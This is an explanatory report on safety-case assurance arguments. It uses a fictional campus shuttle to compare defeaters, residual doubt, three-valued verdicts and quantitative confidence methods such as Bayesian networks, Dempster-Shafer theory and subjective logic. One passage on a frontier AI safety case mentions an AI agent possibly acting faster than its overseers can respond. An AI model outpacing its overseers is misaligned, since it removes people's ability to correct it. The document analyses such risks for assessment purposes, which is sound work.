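An objection enters the case as a defeater, a specific doubt attached to a claim or step. It may contradict a claim ("the shuttle hit a dummy in fog") or only undercut the support for it ("all the dummies were adult-sized"). Suppose an engineer attaches "the doors can close on a passenger's coat" to the sideclaim about the hazard list. The sideclaim and every claim that depends on it then count as unsupported. If an investigation confirms the problem, the team has to change the argument and perhaps the shuttle, for example by adding a sensor to the door edge and a third hazard claim to the case. If the doors already have a sensor that detects cloth, the team can refute the defeater with a second defeater and keep both on file for later reviewers.

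A false premise leaves the claim that rests on it unsupported, but the claim may still be true. For example, the shuttle may be safe even if the hazard list is incomplete, because the missing hazard may be harmless.

The number of refuted defeaters is a poor guide to how thoroughly a team has looked for flaws in its safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which can make a case seem better examined than it is. It recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

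The search for defeaters stops when the justification is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Rushby explains the idea with an example Bertrand Russell devised in 1912. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck because she never considered that the clock might have stopped. A shuttle team that never thought about the doors would be in the same position, even if the doors happened to be harmless.

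An indefeasible justification can still leave doubts, provided the team has examined them and is confident they would not change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these residual doubts by the risk they pose.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the shuttle case |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone poses a risk above the threshold for concern | Nobody has tested the detector in low winter sun |
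| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many might add up to more | An engineer dismissed a warning from a code checker after reading the code |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | Ten such warnings |
| Negligible | Many doubts of one trivial kind stay below the threshold in total | Hundreds of warnings about the layout of the code |

The team has to eliminate or reduce every significant doubt. Minor doubts may remain only if they are manageable as a group. Bloomfield and Rushby write of code warnings, for example, that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

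These classes matter because Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether a case is sound. Moving a doubt from "significant" to "minor" can therefore make an unsound case sound. Bloomfield and Rushby require anyone who does this to show that the chance of having misjudged the doubt, combined with its worst consequence, is below the threshold. But this is an estimate of risk, so a yes-or-no verdict on soundness depends on a judgment of degree. The estimate is especially hard for doubt about whether the hazard list is complete, since nobody knows the worst consequence of a hazard that nobody has thought of.

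Rushby also says the approach assumes a predictable system in a predictable world, and "near-omniscient" insight into how the two will behave. Traditional aircraft come close to meeting these assumptions. They may use as many as 30 separately certified control laws for different phases of flight, because regulators consider a single adaptive law too unpredictable. A shuttle with a learned detector on a campus full of visitors is much further from meeting them. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their account mainly for traditional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants.

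### Graydon's objection

Graydon asks whether formal arguments solve any problem reviewers actually have. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalizing safety arguments, security arguments or something similar, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing.

Just one of the papers tried to show that the errors a machine could catch are common. It cited an earlier review of three safety arguments, which had found 45 flaws:

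| Flaw | Number found |
|---|---|
| Reasons that don't fit the claim | 16 |
| Ambiguous language | 10 |
| Missing key evidence | 5 |
| Irrelevant material that distracts from the issue | 5 |
| Hasty generalization | 4 |
| Wrong conclusion from the evidence | 3 |
| Assuming that the whole has a property because its parts do | 2 |

A strictly formal flaw is one that a checker could still find if meaningless symbols replaced all the terms. According to Graydon, none of these seven kinds of flaw is strictly formal. He also shows how an argument can pass a formal check and still be absurd. In his example, a logic program starts from the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. The program applies its rules correctly, but "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

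Current language models easily spot the two meanings of "bank" and can search a long safety case for ambiguous terms and missing evidence, so Graydon's statement that computers process the form of an argument but not its real-world meaning is out of date. In early experiments that Bloomfield and Rushby took part in, a language model rewrote each claim as an object, a property and an environment so that a logic program could analyze its meaning. AI can therefore help with the kinds of flaw the review found. But a language model's approval of a premise should count only as another reviewer's opinion.

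Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use the safety case to decide about changes to the system, but many of them don't read symbolic logic. Graydon points out that formalizing the argument could make the system less safe if their difficulty reading it leads to more safety errors than the checker finds. He proposes experiments with volunteers to measure both effects.

This part of the objection mostly doesn't apply to Assurance 2.0, which keeps its claims in ordinary language. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for it. Bloomfield and Rushby give plausible reasons for their claim that extra rigor makes cases easier to develop and assess, but they don't compare reviewers who use the method with reviewers who don't. Sideclaims might have exposed some of the 45 flaws, because an author who assumes that safe parts make a safe whole would have to write that assumption down,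 though the author might still believe it afterward.

### A third verdict for weak knowledge

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a middle course between true-or-false verdicts and numbers. Reviewers may also call a claim "uncertain". They may call it true or false on the evidence only if the evidence passes four tests:

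- It points consistently in one direction, and somebody has looked for evidence against it.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or such a source has verified it.
- The people who gathered it used suitable methods correctly.

If the evidence for a claim fails a test, the team may still assume the claim is true, as long as someone can reliably enforce it or can detect when it stops being true and respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

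Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. On a set of test images, it finds cracks about as well as human experts. But experts may find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody knows whether they do. The claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection is therefore uncertain, however good the test results are.

Hafver and colleagues also treat sideclaims differently from other premises. If the sideclaim is true, the conclusion takes the same value as the subclaims beneath it. If the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain. For the shuttle, the two methods give these verdicts on the top claim:

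| Hazard claims | Sideclaim | Assurance 2.0 | Three-valued rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | True | True | True |
| Both true | False or uncertain | Unsupported | Uncertain |
| One false | True | Unsupported | False |
| One false | False or uncertain | Unsupported | Uncertain |

The third row favors the new rule, because a shuttle with an unacceptable risk of leaving its lane isn't acceptably safe. But this reasoning works only if the step also holds in reverse, and some steps don't. For example, a braking controller may still be correct even if the team fails to prove it. In the last row the new rule is too cautious, because an unacceptable risk of leaving the lane makes the shuttle unsafe whether or not the hazard list is complete. This matters little here because neither verdict would let the shuttle carry passengers.

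Hafver and colleagues warn against turning their verdicts into probabilities. If 0.5 stood for complete ignorance, a top claim whose sideclaim nobody believed would come out at 0.5, which a reader could mistake for a finding that the shuttle is as likely to be safe as not. But without numbers, a case with one small uncertainty and a case with fifty large ones can both come out as "uncertain". Hafver and colleagues would accept neither until the team had resolved every uncertainty, and they have not yet tested the method on real cases. The hazard list would be a severe test, because the team could assume that it is complete only if they had a reliable way to detect a missing hazard, and they might not learn of one until a passenger was injured.

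### What reviewers can decide

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call an argument sound if it is valid and its steps are "so well justified that they can be accepted as true". They applied Assurance 2.0 to a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Their draft argument was not yet valid, and some defeaters were still open, including the possibility that the AI could act faster than its overseers could respond. At that stage, they thought they could show at most that the top claim follows if the assumptions are true, the sideclaims hold, the evidence is good enough and the team has dealt with the defeaters.

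Logic can also establish a conditional like that for a finished safety case, but people have to decide whether the conditions hold. In the review that found the 45 flaws, two reviewers each missed some that the other flagged. Two competent panels could reach opposite verdicts on the shuttle without either making a logical mistake, if one trusts the hazard analysis and the other doesn't. A verdict of "sound" is therefore more informative if it comes with a record of who accepted each premise and why.

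Better reviewing can make such a verdict more trustworthy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends bringing in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Barrett and colleagues add that a polished case may be coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the case, for example by predicting how it would change if one piece of evidence proved weak, or by finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

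Suppose a panel declares the shuttle's case sound, and a month later the shuttle closes its doors on a passenger's coat and drags her along the road. Every step of the argument is valid, and the panel may have had good reasons for accepting every premise, but the case was never sound because the sideclaim about the hazard list was false from the start.

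## Methods for calculating confidence in a claim

A panel that accepts every premise of the shuttle's safety case may still be more confident in some premises than in others. It might be nearly certain about the brakes and only fairly sure about the doors, but a verdict of "sound" doesn't show that difference. Confidence methods start with a number for each piece of evidence or basic claim, then combine these numbers step by step up the argument to get a number for the top claim. Different methods combine them differently, and the results can be very far apart.

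Suppose the team has now added the doors to its list of hazards, giving the case three hazard claims. The assessors are 90% confident that the risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low, 85% confident about the risk of leaving the lane, and 80% confident about the doors. Their doubts are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same three figures to compare seven rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the rule assumes |
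|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All three claims must be true, and they may depend on each other in any way |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | All three must be true, and they are independent |
| Conditional product | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All three must be true, and each makes the next more likely |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each claim covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems |
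| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | The same, with unequal shares |
| Highest value | max(0.90, 0.85, 0.80) | 0.90 | The strongest claim already removes every doubt that the others remove |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | The claims remove doubt about the same thing in independent ways |

### When every subclaim has to be true

Suppose that, given what the assessors know, 100 possible states of the world are equally likely. The pedestrian claim is false in 10 of them, the lane claim in 15 and the door claim in 20. If no two claims are false in the same state, one claim is false in 45 states and all three are true in 55. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 20 states in which the door claim is false include all the other failures, and all three claims are true in 80. Confidence that all three are true therefore lies between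 0.55 and 0.80, however the claims are related. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

The product, 0.612, is exact if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change confidence in the others. Independence is doubtful for the shuttle because it uses the same cameras to watch for pedestrians and follow the lane, so a flaw in them would count against both claims. The conditional product allows for this. Learning that the pedestrian claim is true might raise confidence in the lane claim from 0.85 to 0.89, and learning that both are true might raise confidence in the door claim from 0.80 to 0.95. The conditional product is always exact for claims that must all be true, but someone has to supply the conditional figures. This is easiest when the claims describe a sequence, for example that the shuttle detects a pedestrian, brakes if it detects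 one, and stops in time if it brakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby once calculated confidence throughout an argument using the product of the confidences in its claims and the sum of the doubts. They no longer recommend this, because the result falls with every level of the argument and hardly depends on the argument's structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also notes that small doubts can add up to a large one in an argument of typical size. With 100 basic claims at 99% confidence each, the product is 37% and the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero.

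A low confidence figure may be correct. If the top claim depends on 100 independent claims all being true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. A rule that gives a higher figure for the same claims must rely on some fact about how they are connected.

### When subclaims share the work

Two methods can each reduce doubt about the same claim. Suppose a team wants to show that its software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that normal operation never runs. Testing alone makes the team 95% confident of this, and automatic analysis of the program text alone makes it 90% confident. If the analysis also removes 90% of the doubt left after testing, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

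The calculation is sensitive to the assumption of independence when confidence is low. For two subclaims at 49% each, the product of doubts gives 74%, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both methods remove exactly the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. An assessor who can't justify independence can use the highest single value, which is the cautious choice here.

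Multiplying the assessors' doubts about the shuttle's three hazards would give an absurd result. They would be 99.7% confident that the shuttle is safe in all three respects, but only 80% confident that its doors are safe. Good evidence about pedestrians does not show that the doors are safe.

The average is harder to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it, usually with weights, when an argument divides the possible problems by hazard, component or operating condition. In their example with two hazards, they assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in these parts, the result is

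0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905

A weighted average is correct when exactly one of the parts applies. If the shuttle's next trip has a 50% chance of dry weather, a 30% chance of rain and a 20% chance of fog, averaging its chances of coping in each, with those weights, gives its overall chance of coping. But the shuttle can have more than one of the three hazards at once, such as a poor pedestrian detector and dangerous doors, and the top claim needs all three hazard claims to be true. The average of 0.85 is therefore higher than 0.80, the most that probability theory allows for the top claim.

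Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the contradiction by giving the inputs a different meaning. Under the averaging rule, 0.80 for the doors is confidence within the third of the possibilities in which the doors are the issue. Doubt about the doors across all the possibilities is then a third of 0.20, so overall confidence in the door claim is about 93%. The same conversion gives 97% for pedestrians and 95% for the lane, and summing the doubts from the three converted figures also gives an overall confidence of 0.85. The arithmetic is consistent, but the averaging rule will give too high a figure if an assessor enters their answer to the ordinary question, "How sure are you that the door claim is true?"

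### What a sideclaim does to the result

A sideclaim enters by multiplication:

confidence in the parent = k × (combined confidence in the subclaims) × (confidence in the sideclaim)

The middle term comes from one of the seven rules. The optional factor k allows for weakness in the inference and is 1 if the inference is deductive. If there is one subclaim with a confidence of 0.80, the sideclaim has a confidence of 0.90 and k is 0.95, the parent claim has a confidence of 0.684. The formula assumes that the sideclaim's truth doesn't affect confidence in the subclaims.

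If the assessors are 90% confident that the shuttle's hazard list is complete, the product rule's 0.612 falls to 0.551. Even if further trials made them certain of all three hazard claims, confidence in the top claim could rise only to 0.90, because the trials don't test the sideclaim that the list is complete. The same limit applies to the software example, where 99.5% confidence from testing and analysis falls to about 89.6% if the assessors are only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough.

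### Bayesian belief networks

A Bayesian belief network can represent more complicated dependencies. It has a node for each uncertain matter and an arrow from each node to the ones it influences, with no loops. A table for each node gives the probability of its possible states for every combination of states of its "parents", the nodes with arrows leading into it. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, give the general formula:

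P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A full probability table for 20 yes-or-no variables would have more than a million entries, but a Bayesian network for the same variables needs at most 160 probabilities if no node has more than three parents.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to assess what we learn about a piece of software when it passes its tests. Their example has four nodes: the specification, the system, the test oracle and the test result. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the software's output was right. Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the specification, so a mistake there can affect both. If the shuttle's specification gives too small a clearance for wheelchairs, the software will steer the shuttle too close to them and the oracle will mark that as correct.

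The example starts with 99% confidence in the specification. If the specification is correct, the system has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle a 95% chance. If the specification is wrong, these chances fall to 50% and 2%. Before any test, the probability that the system is correct is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.985

If the system passes its tests, the probability that it is correct rises only slightly, to 99.5%, because an incorrect system still passes 33% of the time, while a correct one passes 98.5% of the time. If it fails, there is still a 59% chance that it is correct, since a bad oracle often rejects correct software.

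Bloomfield and Rushby say these inputs were "plucked from the air". The pass rate of 33% also doesn't follow from their table of test probabilities, which gives about 14%. With that figure, belief after a pass would be 99.8%. The discrepancy doesn't matter in an invented example, but a reader of a real safety case could easily miss one like it, because the software doesn't show the arithmetic.

The network still helps find the weak point, which here is the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for how easily engineers can test the specification, and allow testing only if the specification scores well. The chance that an incorrect system passes then falls from 33% to 13%, and belief after a pass rises to 99.85%. They think such what-if comparisons matter more than the values. They also insist that people build each network by hand, because an argument diagram doesn't show how its subclaims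 depend on each other.

Other methods build the network from the argument with standard formulas. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe one by Hobbs and Lloyd. For each step, the user chooses "noisy AND" if the parent claim needs all its subclaims, or "noisy OR" if one is enough. Each subclaim also gets a link weight w, and the step gets a leakage value λ for doubt that the subclaims don't explain. For a noisy AND with independent subclaims whose doubts are d₁, d₂ and so on, the usual form gives

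confidence in the parent = (1 − λ) × (1 − w₁d₁) × (1 − w₂d₂) × …

With no leakage and every weight at 1, this is the product rule, which gives 0.612 for the shuttle's three hazard claims. If every weight is 0.5, so that each false subclaim only halves belief in the parent claim, the result is 0.791. The extra 0.179 comes entirely from cases in which at least one hazard claim is false.

Nešić and colleagues object to including such cases. Including them requires an estimate of how likely the shuttle is to be acceptably safe when, for example, its doors are not. They consider this difficult at best, and they argue that a premise doesn't belong in the argument if the parent claim can be true without it. They leave those cases out, so their result is a lower limit on confidence. If the parent claim is certain whenever all three hazard claims are true, the limit for the shuttle is again 0.612.

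### How much a passed test should count

The testing example ends with 99.5% confidence, though the tests contributed little of it. Bayes' rule separates what the assessors believed before from what the evidence added. For a claim C and evidence E, it can take the form

odds on C after E = odds on C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Before the tests, the odds that the system was correct were about 66 to 1. A correct system is about three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one (0.985 / 0.331), so a pass raises the odds to about 197 to 1, or 99.5% confidence. Someone who started at 50% would be only 75% confident after the same result.

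Good's measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of that ratio:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The score is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim. Scores for independent pieces of evidence can be added together. With logarithms to base 10, the passed tests have a score of 0.47. If engineers first screen the specification, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, the score is 0.87.

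The shuttle's 20 trials with dummies score about the same as the unscreened tests. A detector that misses one dummy in 20 would still pass all 20 trials 36% of the time. If a good detector always passes, the ratio is 2.8 and the score is 0.45. After 90 successful trials, the score against the detector that misses one in 20 would be 2. But a detector that finds adults on foot perfectly and misses people in wheelchairs would pass every trial with an adult-sized standing dummy, just as a good detector would, so the score against it is zero after both 20 and 90 trials.

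Bloomfield and Rushby use measures like this to decide whether evidence is good enough to include in the argument. They then carry P(C | E), the confidence in the claim given the evidence, up the argument. P(C | E) combines the assessors' earlier belief with the effect of the evidence. A reviewer who sees only 99.5% can't tell whether the earlier belief or the evidence produced it, so a safety case should report both the measure and P(C | E).

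The product of doubts can also overstate confidence by counting a team's earlier belief twice. In the example about unreachable code, suppose the team was already 90% confident before using either method. If the analysis leaves confidence at 90%, it has added nothing, so confidence after both methods should be the 95% that testing alone supports. The product of doubts still gives 99.5%. If the team had started at 50% and the two methods were independent, Bayes' rule would give 99.4%, almost the same as the product of doubts.

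### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes the two by assigning belief to sets of possibilities. An assessor might give a "mass" of 0.6 to the shuttle being safe, 0.1 to its being unsafe, and 0.3 to the set that contains both, because part of the evidence doesn't favor either. Belief that the shuttle is safe is then 0.6, and the plausibility that it is safe is 0.9, or one minus the belief that it is unsafe. The gap of 0.3 measures ignorance, and further evidence can narrow it by raising the belief or lowering the plausibility.

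Dempster's rule combines the masses m₁ and m₂ from two independent sources:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K)

K is the conflict, the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B and C that have nothing in common. Dividing by 1 − K discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they add to one.

When no source reports any disbelief, there is no conflict, and the rule gives the same result as the product of doubts. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, assume this throughout: for every element of the case, they divide the mass between confidence and uncertainty and set disbelief to zero. If two pieces of evidence B and C independently support claim A, with confidence g(B) and g(C), their formula is

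g(A) = p·g(B) + q·g(C) − p·q·g(B)·g(C)

where p and q are the confidence that B and C are each relevant to A. With p and q at 1, evidence at 0.50 and 0.75 gives 0.875. For claims that the parent needs together, they use a version of noisy AND, which gives 0.375 for the same two values when both have full weight. The choice between the two formulas matters more here than any likely error in the inputs.

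The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is a 1979 example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, in which two doctors examine the same patient. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through a version of it.

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Brain tumor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The doctors agree only that there is a small chance of a tumor. The conflict K is 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and gives a belief of 1 that there is a tumor, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

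This result is justified if both doctors are completely reliable, because the first gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none, which leaves only a tumor. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the problem to the assumption of complete reliability, since real experts are sometimes wrong. One remedy is to reduce each doctor's masses before combining them. If we trust each doctor only 90% and give the other 10% to "any of the three", Dempster's rule assigns about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 5% to "any of the three" and 1% to a tumor, which is about what both doctors first gave it.

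Another remedy, Yager's rule, treats conflict as ignorance. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, which argues for a rival theory, applies the rule to two doctors who each give 0.9 to a different diagnosis and 0.1 to a tumor, and gets 0.99 for "any of the three" and 0.01 for a tumor. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, surveys the many other rules researchers have proposed. For a safety case, the amount of conflict may be more useful than any combined result. If two assessors disagree this strongly about why the shuttle stopped in the road, the team should find the reason for the disagreement before combining their judgments.

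Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these methods are plausible for judging evidence, but not for judging the reasoning built on it. In their view, the methods try to assess logical soundness, objections and the strength of support all at once, and so assess the logic poorly. They prefer to check the logic and resolve objections first, and to calculate confidence only for a case that has passed. They therefore have less need for a separate measure of disbelief, but a team whose evidence still conflicts gets no help from their numbers.

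### Subjective logic

Subjective logic divides each opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. The usual method starts from r observations for a claim and s against it, and adds a constant W to get a total n = r + s + W. Each part of the opinion is a share of that total:

b = r/n, d = s/n, u = W/n

W sets how much evidence it takes to reduce uncertainty, and is normally 2 for a yes-or-no question. With 18 successes and no failures, belief is 18/20, disbelief is zero and uncertainty is 2/20, so the opinion is (0.90, 0, 0.10). With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

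An opinion can be converted into a single probability by adding the belief to the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate. The base rate is the probability one would use without any evidence, usually 0.5. For 18 successes and no failures, this gives 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. A record of 94 successes and 4 failures also gives 0.95, but its opinion is (0.94, 0.04, 0.02). Unlike the opinion, the single probability does not distinguish a short perfect record from a long imperfect one.

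That 0.95 is an estimate of how often the shuttle will succeed, not confidence that a claim about the shuttle is true. The two are easily confused, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its detector found 2,334 traffic cones in a test set and missed 106. The formulas give (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008), which the paper attaches to a claim about the detector's performance, adding some uncertainty because the test set may be poor. But the truth of such a claim depends on the performance it requires. Assuming that the test images are representative and the detections independent, these results make the claim almost certain if the detector has to find 90% of cones and almost certainly false if it has to find 98%, so a belief of 0.96 is wrong in both cases.

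Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also update opinions while the vehicle drives, so far in simulation. A monitor checks 10 video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Ten clean frames give an opinion of (0.83, 0, 0.17), and a violation in one of them changes it to (0.75, 0.08, 0.17). The method merges that opinion with the existing one, then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty. The researchers chose this departure from Bayes' rule so that confidence would fall immediately after a violation and recover slowly. The result may work well as an alarm, but it can't be read as the probability that the claim is true.

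Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend subjective logic to whole arguments. The work comes from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, with the companies Luxoft and Bosch. They give each claim, assumption and piece of evidence an opinion, and each connection an operation:

- If the parent needs all its subclaims, multiply their opinions, in a version of the product rule that also handles uncertainty.
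- If any one subclaim is enough, use the matching operation for "or".
- If several sources support the same claim, fuse their opinions, with different operations for independent and dependent sources.

Every link also has two opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if it is false. In the worked example, these are (0.95, 0, 0.05) and (0, 1, 0). The opinions for the three pieces of evidence are (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which give (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) for the top claim. Even perfect evidence would give only (0.86, 0, 0.14), because every link adds a little uncertainty. Reviewers can therefore see how much of the uncertainty comes from the reasoning.

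The second link opinion, (0, 1, 0), treats a conclusion as false whenever its premise is false. Herd and colleagues call this conservative. It is reasonable for a hazard claim, since the shuttle isn't safe if its doors are dangerous. It is less reasonable for evidence, because a failed attempt to prove the braking controller correct would count as disbelief in the controller.

When the top claim depends on an assumption, a team can leave the claim conditional ("the shuttle is acceptably safe, if the hazard list is complete") or combine it with an opinion about the assumption, which the method then marks as used to avoid counting it twice. Leaving the claim conditional is more honest when the team has no good basis for an opinion about the assumption.

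Herd and colleagues point out that several performance measures often come from the same dataset or model, which violates the independence assumption behind multiplication and the usual form of fusion. They don't yet have a systematic way to handle this. People must also supply more link opinions as the argument grows.

### Levels and counts instead of probabilities

Some assessors would rather not give probabilities. Certus, a method by Diemert and Weber, lets them choose from nine verbal levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and write a rule for each step. A common rule gives the parent the lowest level among its subclaims. Applied to the probabilities of the shuttle's three claims, this rule would give 0.80, the highest value that the Fréchet bounds allow, so it is less cautious than it looks. It also gives the same result for 30 subclaims at the same level as for three, although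 with more claims there are more chances for one to be false.

A Baconian probability counts resolved objections, called defeaters. In the notation explained in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), a team that has identified 20 defeaters and resolved 18 has a confidence of 18|20, read as "18 out of 20". This isn't a probability of 0.9, and the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. Defeaters that inflate confidence would also raise the count.

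### Allowing for a wrong argument

Whatever method produces it, confidence in an argument matters because of what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby take a "chain of confidence" formula from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_notok

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_notok is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a fatal accident is one in a billion per hour. The assessors are 95% confident in the argument, and they think the chance would be one in 100,000 per hour if it were wrong. Then

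R = 0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 500 times the risk that the safety case claims, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the design until R_ok was zero would barely change the total. To reduce the total to two in a billion, the assessors would need about 99.99% confidence in the argument.

With the same evidence and the same two risks, the choice of combination rule changes the formula's estimated risk by a factor of about 145. Adding the doubts for the three hazard claims gives a confidence of 0.55 and a total risk of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, while multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.997 and a total risk of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby attached little significance to the absolute confidence values from their earlier method and advised using them only for comparison.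 The chain formula needs an absolute value, so its total is only as reliable as that value.

Comparisons between safety measures may still be valid. Cutting doubt about the argument from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the total risk about tenfold. Making an accident ten times less likely to kill anyone if the argument is wrong would have about the same effect. Driving the shuttle at walking pace might achieve part of that reduction, including for some hazards missing from the list.

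## What happens when the calculations are tested with counterexamples

The examples that inventors choose for their confidence methods usually produce plausible numbers. To test twelve published methods harder, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's worked example. They then changed the example in a way that should have had either an obvious effect on confidence or none, and recalculated. Wherever possible they kept the inventors' own weights and rules, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse of the method.

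Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related calculus, and one takes a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway often had difficulty reproducing the examples. One paper had typing errors in its equations, another left out parameters that they had to find by trial and error, and a third had a wrong printed figure, as its authors confirmed. Two papers had no reproducible example. In another, Graydon and Holloway could recalculate only part of the network, and they didn't understand the paper's claims well enough to design a fair variation. They found counterexamples to the other nine methods.

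A counterexample shows that a method isn't reliable in every case, but not how often it fails. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still work better than the alternatives on average. They think its supporters have to show this with experiments or historical studies, but they found only one student experiment and one survey of experts. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong.

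### Good evidence that hides a failure

Their main example starts from a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, whose original case had two hazards. Graydon and Holloway expanded it to 21. Each of the first 20 hazards has a formal proof that the design eliminates it, and assessors rate each proof 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain. The last hazard has test results and a failure analysis, which together come to 0.815 sufficient. The method takes the average with equal weights:

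(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what they wanted it to show. The assessors cut its sufficiency to 0.05 and raise its insufficiency to 0.9. The result is

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues rejected one version of their argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the case passes. It also passes, at 0.777, if all the proofs are correct but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety case allows.

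Graydon and Holloway found the same kind of masking in six methods, including these three:

| Example | What they changed | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine software with four safety requirements | Very low confidence that it meets one of them | 98.8% of belief on "very high confidence" | 97.3% |
| Airspeed probe on an aircraft | The probe fails more often than the limit allows | Mostly "high" confidence | Mostly "medium" |
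| Airport X-ray scanner | A software test fails, although a proof supports the software | 0.94 belief that it can't give an overdose | 0.90 |

The scanner result is the easiest to defend because a separate timer should protect passengers even if the software fails. The engine result is much harder to defend because meeting three safety requirements doesn't make up for failing the fourth.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that masking is a concern, and concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that the case must pass a soundness check before any calculation. A subclaim with such low confidence would "surely not have been adjudged true" at that stage, so the team would have to fix the case first.

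That deals with the faulty proof, provided somebody knows about it. It works less well for a claim that is doubtful but not hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold at which a claim counts as true, and their own illustrations include subclaims at 80% and, in an example they borrowed, 48%. Imagine a longer hazard list for the hospital shuttle, with 19 hazard claims at 95% confidence and the claim about the doors at 80%. The average is

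(19 × 0.95 + 0.80) / 20 = 94.25%

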